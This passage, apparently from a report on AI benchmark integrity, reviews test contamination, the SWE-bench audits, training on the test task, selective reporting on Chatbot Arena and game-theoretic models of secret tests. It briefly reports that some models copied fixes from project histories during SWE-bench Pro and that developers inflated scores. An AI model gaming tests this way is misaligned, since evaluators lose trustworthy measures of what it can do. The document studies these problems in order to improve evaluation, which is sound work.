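Evaluators can instead write a new test to the same specifications as the old one and give the model both. Koretz and Barron used similar reasoning when they compared Kentucky's state test with a national one. The difference between the model's two scores includes any advantage it gained from the old test being public, whether through leaked answers or practice on similar questions, but the comparison works only if the tests are equally hard.

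The best-known twin benchmark is GSM1k, written to match GSM8k, a 2021 set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from AI. Checkers who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

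Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the leading 2024 models hardly changed. With tests of this size, chance could produce a gap of about three points, so the small differences may not reflect contamination. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop further, though this explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

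The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Also, a model that can solve 95% of a test without having seen the answers can gain at most five percentage points from knowing them.

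Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, found larger gaps on part of TruthfulQA, which asks about common false beliefs. They accepted their twin question set only after it passed four checks: older models did about equally well on both sets, the questions were similar in meaning, and neither a trained classifier nor human readers could tell the two sets apart. Some of the 20 models they tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. GPT-4's gap was 11 points and Mistral 7B's was 8.5.

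Those gaps are less certain than they look, because the margin of error on the difficulty check was about eight points for one of the older models. Haimes and colleagues describe the gaps as evidence that developers game evaluations, but an accidental leak would have the same effect. The gaps also didn't closely match signs of memorization. In an earlier study by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, Mistral 7B reproduced hidden TruthfulQA answer options word for word 15% of the time and GPT-4 did so 12% of the time, although GPT-4's score was more inflated. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

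### Planting a test on purpose

The clearest way to measure the effect of a leak is to train models on the test deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models on web text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and had to write out solutions instead of choosing from a list.

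Including up to ten copies of the test in the training data made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. That many copies made up a large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. The altered questions exposed the memorization completely because these models had no real mathematical ability. A stronger model would solve some of the altered problems without having memorized them, so its accuracy would fall less.

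Long answers are harder to reproduce from memory because the model can make an error at each token. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. Scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by a factor of about two in lightly contaminated ones.

Even a single copy of the test in the training data made the reference solutions more predictable to the model, though it hardly changed the score. It increased predictability more than unlimited training on clean data would have, according to the researchers' extrapolation. An outside auditor would struggle to detect the effect, because the comparison requires an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the test.

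Scores on multiple-choice tests seem easier to inflate. Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven such tests in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio). The table shows the models' accuracy on questions absent from the training data and on questions planted 4, 12 or 144 times.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
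|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Most recent models train on far more text than this, however, and Bordt and colleagues found that the effect can then disappear. They planted questions fairly early in the training of the smallest model, then continued training it on new text. After another five times the Chinchilla amount, the model did no better on the planted questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on the others. They also planted four complete tests, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

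This is good evidence that not every leak invalidates a score. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more fresh data dilutes contamination in written answers too. But how much a model forgets depends on the training that follows the leak. When Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text, part of the effect remained. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies bunched at the start or the end. A model that is trained on the test near the end of its training also has no time to forget it.

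The evidence on forgetting is indirect for the largest models. Bordt and colleagues estimate from Llama 3 405B's training settings that it had forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but this doesn't establish whether it forgot any of the rest. A developer who argues that a leak was harmless should therefore be able to say when in training it occurred, how many copies of the leaked material there were and how much new text followed.

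### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Bad marking can make a score wrong just as leaked answers can, and the history of the programming benchmark SWE-bench shows how hard it can be to separate the two. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It then runs tests that the model can't see, to check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed a review in which three experts checked each candidate. Companies soon quoted scores on it in most major model launches.

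By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems. The 82 problems found faulty make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

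OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that they could only have remembered. All three reproduced fixes or parts of problem descriptions for some tasks. The published examples vary in strength as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the description almost word for word and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the lines below it, but the real fix was to delete them, so they were in the old code that every tested model gets to read. Quoting them shows that the model was trained on the project, but not necessarily on the solution. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

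Overly strict tests lower the score by rejecting good solutions, while remembered fixes raise it. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, so bad marking could explain most of the slowdown. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced a certain parameter. The tests required that parameter, but it was not in the problem statement. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, which is only a rough indication of the inflation because some may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped on ordinary problems. A newly written set of comparable problems would have given a better estimate.

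OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its memory probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had recited a complete fix. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

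Many of the faults were the same as before, including overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, which cause good work to fail. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, solutions had also leaked in a different way, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied them from the projects' stored histories during the test.

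By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In at least 36 others, the model met requirements that the instructions had left out or misstated. It could have worked them out from the surrounding code, guessed, or known the answer.

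The broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if the model passed all 249 of them, it must also have passed at least 338 tasks in which the audit found no fault, or 46% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, the total score, including any broken tasks passed, was 23.3%. At least 23 of the 57 points gained therefore came from sound tasks. Much of that gain is probably real improvement, but copied solutions could also have raised scores on sound tasks, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they did.

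Passing a sound test doesn't guarantee useful work either. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The fixes came from 2024 and 2025 agents. METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

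Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Scoring SWE-bench Pro on only its 482 sound tasks would remove most of the known marking errors, but copied or remembered solutions could still raise the score.

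## How developers fit models to a known test, and when hiding it helps

A developer can raise a benchmark score even if the model was never trained on the answers. It can train the model on similar questions if it knows what the test questions look like, and it can publish only the best result if it is able to enter several versions of the model. Hiding the test helps only if the developer has enough to lose by failing and expects the hidden test to cover what matters.

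### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test's tasks, but not its questions, during training. The paper calls this "training on the test task". Some developers do it openly, by mixing instructions and practice questions into the ordinary training text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixes did best on benchmarks, which prepares a model for those benchmarks even if nobody adds practice questions.

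To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 open base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet become chatbots. They compared models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention these practices. Some models had used far more computing power in training than others, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

*A* = α·max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

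*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, and *r* is the score it would get by guessing. Models only guess until log *C* reaches *c*, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises after that. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

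The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 practice questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the extra training had not made all the models perform equally well.

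The researchers also created the gap on purpose by giving older models extra training. These models beat the same models without it by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups further removed the difference.

Leaked test questions might also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers looked at HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each question has four possible answers, but the usual scoring method doesn't list them for the model. Instead, it picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers listed the four options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by more than 11 points. Removing the list from MMLU reduced their lead. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

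| Test | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

A model that had memorized the answers would probably have done well in either format. The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions, and is weak evidence that they know more. If a rule treated MMLU as a measure of knowledge, a developer could gain several points by training its model on the format. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this, just as it doesn't in schools.

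GSM8K scores are harder to interpret, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of word problems may really have become better at them. Its higher score would then accurately measure what it can do now, but it would still be misleading as evidence that the developer had found a better way to train models in general.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training for the test task as cheating. Users want models that can follow instructions and answer questions, and there is no obvious point at which useful training becomes test preparation. The researchers compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on test-task training,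 since outsiders can rarely establish what a model was trained on.

Their remedy is to give every model the same ample training for the test before comparing them. Before this extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models, an older open family, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

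Giving models equal practice before a test makes comparisons fairer, but it is less useful for approving a product. The tester needs to be able to train the model, which the developer of a closed model may not allow, and the score describes a version that nobody sells. Regulators can make better use of this method to assess what other people could make a model do. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so a safety test without that extra training may underestimate the risk.

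### Publishing only the best result

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. It tests them on 500 questions and publishes the highest score. The standard error is 1.79 percentage points, and the largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The published score will therefore be about

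80 + 1.54 × 1.79 = 82.8%.

None of the ten versions is actually that good. With two versions the expected best score is 81.0%, and with a hundred it is 84.5%. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so picking the best one raises the score less. If half the variance in the scores is common to all ten, the expected best score falls to about 81.9%.

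The effect on the chance of reaching a pass mark can be much larger. In the first section's example, a model with a true accuracy of 78% had a one in seven chance of reaching 80% by luck. If a developer tests ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about four in five.

After the developer has chosen a version, a tester with new questions can estimate its true accuracy by testing it again. The second score will be right on average, because the luck that helped the version get chosen doesn't carry over. Someone who sees only the published score can't correct for that luck without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

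### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard with no answer key to leak. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores by giving each model a strength *s* and assuming that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *sᵢ*/(*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). They convert the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

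Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under code names and published a score for only one. They counted 27 versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

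The entry differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the private tests helped, but their figures don't agree. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose how much the simulated versions varied, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. The objection is sound, and neither figure is a good estimate of what happened on the real leaderboard.

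The experiment on the live site is better evidence. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences even if they aren't statistically significant. The margins were about 20 points either way, so if the errors are independent, publishing the best score from ten identical copies would add about 16 points on average.

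LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to just under 52%. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as people vote on the released model, just as a retest removes a lucky score. This may take a while if the 3,000 earlier votes still count, since another 2,000 would leave about 7 of the 11 points.

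But real versions are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would easily explain. LMArena, now called Arena, sees no problem if one version really is better, because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. It also argues that companies would otherwise choose among their versions privately.

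That defense works if the voters' preferences are what a buyer or regulator cares about. A version may win because it is more capable, or because it suits the people who vote on this site. More votes reduce the effect of luck but can't show which explanation is right, since they come from the same sort of people. LMArena's statistical reply therefore doesn't address the case where a developer customizes a model to win votes, as Meta did.

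Companies can also train on requests from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with seven billion parameters on data in which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the site. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena requests, using GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

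LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that its results have a 98.6% correlation with human voters' rankings, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that this holds for models trained specifically on Arena data. MMLU is also a poor test of conversation, so a model could have become a more helpful chatbot without scoring higher on it. The experiment is good evidence that practice on Arena's requests raises scores on similar requests, but weak evidence that users gain nothing.

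The largest companies have the most such data to practice on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. LMArena disputed Singh and colleagues' account of how little goes to open models, but the two sides' totals are close. Singh and colleagues' figures for models with downloadable weights and for fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, and LMArena's figure for all open models is 40.9%.

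Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena adopted a milder rule in May 2025. Any company may test several versions, but if it tests more than ten in parallel, the published score is "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes. Only the company still sees the private results, so it could try ten versions and publish one without the label. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't let anyone stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but it still allows anonymous tests of unreleased models.

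A regulator that accepts scores from developers could require them to report every version they tested, and could then run the chosen version on new questions.

### When to announce what is on a test

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether an examiner should announce what a test will cover. He compares the problem to catching speeding drivers. If the police announce which stretch of road they are watching, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep it secret, drivers may slow down everywhere. But they may not slow down at all if the fine is small or the chance of getting caught is low.

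Suppose there are 100 skills, and teaching a model each one costs its developer 1 unit. The test covers 10 of them, and the developer pays a penalty for each tested skill the model lacks. The table shows how many skills the developer will teach.

| Penalty | Test announced | Test hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

If the test is announced, a penalty of either 5 or 20 units for each missing skill is more than the 1 unit it takes to teach one, so the developer teaches the ten skills on the test and ignores the other 90, which carry no penalty. If the test is hidden, each skill has a one in ten chance of being on it. With a penalty of 20, the average penalty for leaving out a skill is 20 × 0.1 = 2 units. That is more than the 1 unit it takes to teach the skill, so the developer teaches all 100. With a penalty of 5, the average is only 0.5 units, so the developer teaches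 none.

A hidden test therefore works when the penalty multiplied by the share of skills tested exceeds the cost of teaching a skill. With ten skills tested, the penalty has to be above 10. If the penalty is between 1 and 10, the examiner does better by announcing the test, and if it is below 1, the developer teaches nothing either way. Testing more skills lowers the penalty needed. If the hidden test covered 25 skills, a penalty of 5 would be enough, because the average penalty for leaving out a skill would be 1.25, more than the cost of 1 to teach it.

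The best choice also depends on how hard the skills are to learn. If each skill took 3 units of effort instead of 1, the developer would no longer teach any of them for a hidden test with a penalty of 20, but would still teach the ten on an announced test. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning hard. By the same logic, a hidden test might lead a large AI company to improve its model broadly but a small one to give up. It is probably better to announce a voluntary test with mild consequences, while the case for secrecy is stronger for a test that decides whether a model may be sold. If the ten tested skills are the only ones that matter, there is no reason to hide them.

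Real developers won't respond this sharply. A language model doesn't learn skills one at a time with a fixed amount of effort for each, since the same training may improve many skills, including some that aren't on the test. The effect of a hidden test also depends on what the developer expects to be on it. The example assumes that the developer thinks every skill is equally likely to be tested. Suppose instead that it believes 50 of them have an 18% chance of being tested and the other 50 have a 2% chance. With a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for leaving out a skill is 3.6 units in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the developer teaches only the first 50.

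### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In Lazear's example, the examiner knows about all 100 skills. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 NeurIPS paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes the harder case in which the evaluator doesn't know everything that matters. It treats testing as a game between an evaluator who wants a model that serves society well and a developer who wants only a high score.

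Let *F* be the set of all tasks that matter and |*F*| the number of tasks in it. Each task *f* has a weight *μ*(*f*), its share of the total importance to society, and the weights add up to 1. If *f*(*θ*) is the score of model *θ* on task *f*, the model's value to society is

*u*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) *f*(*θ*),

its average score with each task counted according to its importance. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer knows a set of its own that may be larger. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then builds its model, and finally the evaluator runs the test.

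Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks that omits part of *F*, no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society. Any model that doesn't get the top score on the published list could be excellent at a missing task that matters more than everything on the list combined. Society would prefer that model, but the developer has no reason to build it.

They say published tests inevitably fall short, but the proof shows only that such a test can fail badly in some possible cases. If the skills a test leaves out tend to improve along with those it measures, the test may work quite well. Hiding the test also can't help with an omitted task that the developer has never heard of.

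Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows and keeps the list secret. The developer has to guess which task will come up, and it gives task *f* the probability *π*(*f*). Its best strategy is to build the model with the highest average score, weighted by *π*. If it thinks the evaluator might test Swahili, it has a reason to improve the model's Swahili, even if the evaluator has no such test. A hidden test can therefore encourage work on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, but only because the developer overestimates the range of tasks the evaluator can test.

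The more closely the developer's expectations match society's needs, the less society can lose. If *θ*\* is the best model for society and *θ*ᴹ is the one the developer builds, then

*u*(*θ*\*) − *u*(*θ*ᴹ) ≤ 4*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*).

*B* is the largest difference there can be between two models' scores on any one task. If scores run from 0 to 100, it is at most 100 points. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of weights are:

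TV(*μ*, *π*) = ½ Σ |*μ*(*f*) − *π*(*f*)|.

The distance between two mixes of tasks is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no tasks. Suppose society's needs are 50% medicine, 30% law and 20% programming, and the developer expects a test that is 45% medicine, 25% law and 30% programming. The distance is ½(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.1, so society loses at most 0.4*B*, or 40 points on tasks scored from 0 to 100.

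The proof uses the fact that the developer's model is at least as good as *θ*\* under the weights *π*. If society's weights are similar to *π*, switching to them can change each model's average by only a limited amount, so *θ*\* can't be much better than the developer's model under society's weights.

The loss can never exceed *B*, the largest possible difference on any task, so the formula is no use once the distance passes one quarter. Applying the same argument directly to the difference between the two models' scores gives a tighter bound, 2*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*), which is informative up to a distance of one half.

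### What repeated testing gives away

A test with one randomly chosen task would be too inaccurate a basis for approving a model, so the evaluator needs to use more tasks. But in Truong and colleagues' game, the developer sees each task after the evaluator has used it, so the developer also learns more from a longer test about what to expect next time.

Suppose the evaluator uses *k* tasks in each round. After *t* rounds the developer has seen *m* = *kt* of them, counting repeats. Truong and colleagues assume that it starts with exactly the right expectations, so that *π* = *μ*, and then updates them as it sees more tasks. Its new expectations are an average of what it believed at first and what it has seen, with weight *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) on what it has seen. The distance from society's needs can't be larger than that weight, so society's loss is at most

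4*B* · *m*/(*m* + |*F*|).

With 400 tasks in *F*, the limit is 0.36*B* after the developer has seen 40 of them. Once *m* passes about a third of |*F*|, here 133 tasks, the limit exceeds *B* and is no longer useful, because the loss can't exceed *B* anyway. An evaluator that used eight tasks a round would pass that point in the 17th round. (With the tighter version of the first formula, that point would come when *m* reached |*F*|.) Truong and colleagues write that the loss eventually rises to 4*B*, which is impossible. The formula gives only a ceiling, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

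The developer learns this quickly because it sees the tasks themselves. A regulator could reveal much less by testing on many tasks at once and releasing only an overall score, though repeated scores on one secret test set also reveal something about it.

The evaluator can also learn. In the second version of the game, it looks for an important task that its test neglects before each round, and it is more likely to find the larger gaps. It then shifts a share *ρ* of the test's weight to that task and others like it. Truong and colleagues suggest finding the gaps through reports of failures in use and reviews of which languages and skills a test covers. The expected loss is then at most the smaller of these two quantities:

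*m*/(*m* + |*F*|) and (1 − *ρ*)ᵗ √(*D*/2) + *ε*.

*D* measures how far the original test was from society's needs, and *ε* is an error that remains because each correction closes only part of the gap. The first quantity is small in early rounds, when the developer has seen few tasks. The second shrinks as the evaluator corrects the test. If *ρ* is 0.1, the part that depends on the original test falls to a tenth of its starting value after 22 rounds.

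Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who keeps correcting its test can eventually realign the developer's incentives with society's needs. Their formula guarantees this only if *ε* is close to zero. In one of their numerical checks *ε* was about 0.4, so the guaranteed limit on losses never fell below about 0.4, although the simulated losses were far smaller.

They tested the theory with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to extract eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which required only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

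The developer neglected the other four skills when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many it published. Hiding the tasks brought the developer close to the best result for society, but only if it knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks to measure its own progress. If it lacked either, most of the shortfall remained.

The researchers then ran the game for 200 rounds. The loss kept growing without corrections, but rose and then fell with them. Without corrections, it also grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. The total loss ranged from under 0.1 to more than 7, or roughly 0.04 per round at the high end. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected the test slowly, conditions that Truong and colleagues say describe many current benchmarks.

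They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks per round. It gave about 10 when corrections were slow and 12 when they were fast, but the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34, respectively. In the fast case, at least, a wide range of numbers worked almost equally well. The advice to reveal less when corrections are slow seems more reliable than any exact number.

The simulation is a useful check on the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about how AI companies behave. Although the questions came from a real benchmark, the simulated developer was designed to follow the theory's assumptions.

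### Whether developers know what society needs

In this theory, a hidden test works well only if the developer knows what society needs and expects the evaluator to test for it. Truong and colleagues say that developers have recently been well informed about new capabilities, and mention OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath and FrontierScience. These benchmarks are evidence that a large company can measure advanced mathematics and science, but not that it knows how well its model serves speakers of less common languages or what harm the model might do to people who never use it.

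Companies learn about their customers' needs from the requests they receive, but even a large collection of requests can be unrepresentative, as Chatbot Arena's has been. Singh and colleagues note that its users lean towards software developers, and that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

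Suppose a developer had based its expectations on the 2023 requests, and the 2025 requests were exactly what society needed. The change in languages alone would put the distance between them at 0.196 or more. The upper limit on the loss would then be at least 0.78*B* under the original formula and at least 0.39*B* under the tighter one, so the theory would no longer guarantee a good result. The actual loss could be much lower, since a model that improves in English often improves in other languages too.

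A developer that understands society's needs perfectly may still not expect the evaluator to test for them. If past tests have mostly covered mathematics and programming in English, the developer can reasonably expect future tests to do the same. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on developers' beliefs, which are hard to measure and may not be consistent. They also point out that evaluators add new tests slowly. HELM, a long-running public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

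A regulator could shape those expectations by announcing which areas a test will cover and how much each counts, while keeping the tasks secret. Developers would then have less reason to work on anything outside the announced areas. But the alternative is to rely on developers overestimating what the regulator can test, which would be hard to sustain if the regulator had to explain each refusal to approve a model.

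## Keeping test questions secret

Even when a regulator keeps its test questions secret, the people who write the questions and mark the answers see them. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions pass through those too. The table shows the main arrangements and who can read the questions under each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who can read the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Each public file carries a unique code, so that developers can filter it out of their training data | Everyone |
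| Encrypted file | The file is public but needs a password, which the creators often publish beside it | Anyone who decrypts it |
| Scoring server | Entrants send answers or whole programs to the organizer, who marks them | The organizer, and the entrants if they send only answers |
| Semi-private set | The organizer doesn't publish the questions but sends them to commercial models | The organizer and the developers of those models |
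| Private reserve | The creators publish some questions and hold back others | For the reserve, the creators and any developer whose interface they use |
| Public design, private content | The organizer explains what the test measures and how, but hides the questions | The organizer and any developer whose interface it uses |
| Encoded release | The creators publish numbers from inside a model instead of the text | The creators, and anyone who manages to decode the numbers |

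### Marked and encrypted files

A canary string is a long random code that appears nowhere else on the web. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks from 2022, includes one in its files and asks developers to leave any document containing it out of their training data. The code also works as a rough detector, because a model that can complete it must have trained on something that included it, though that may only have been a web page about the code. The method works only if developers cooperate and every copy keeps the code. A rephrased question loses it, so a canary string would not have kept the GPQA questions out of Soofi S.

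Encryption keeps test questions from programs that collect training text from the web, since those programs don't enter passwords. GPQA distributes its questions in an encrypted file and gives the password on the same page, so anyone can open it, including an AI agent that can run programs. The protection also ends once a readable copy exists elsewhere, like the one on Hugging Face that the Soofi S developers' software used. Both methods can prevent accidental collection, but neither would slow down a developer that wanted the questions.

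### Hidden questions and the developer's interface

The simplest kind of scoring server lets entrants download the questions and upload their answers. Entrants can read everything except the answer key, and could pay experts to work out the answers. In a stricter version, entrants submit a program and the organizer runs it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software this way. Truong, Wang and colleagues say in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that NIST often keeps its test images secret even after an evaluation ends.

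An evaluator can do the same with an open language model by downloading it. But few companies will hand over a closed model, because its weights, or parameters, are very valuable to competitors. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark, although some have had access to weights for other safety tests.

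Most outside tests of closed models go through the developer's interface, or API. The evaluator has to send each prompt to the developer's servers in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep records, but the evaluator has no good way to check. A prompt that stays in a log could end up in the next model's training data by accident. The evaluator never sends the answer key, but anyone with the questions can try to solve them. Some developers also get questions by agreement, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, which it funded.

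ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, has separate sets of tasks for these levels of exposure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each in the second version of the test. The semi-private set has gone through commercial interfaces, so it carries some risk of leakage, while the fully private set decides the final results of a competition. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the risk of leakage as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

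The third version keeps the same division but publishes much less. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the new version has more private tasks than public ones. Its public tasks demonstrate the format and deliberately leave out some of what the private ones require, so practicing on them should help less. However, because the two sets test somewhat different things, a gap between a model's public and private scores no longer shows overfitting.

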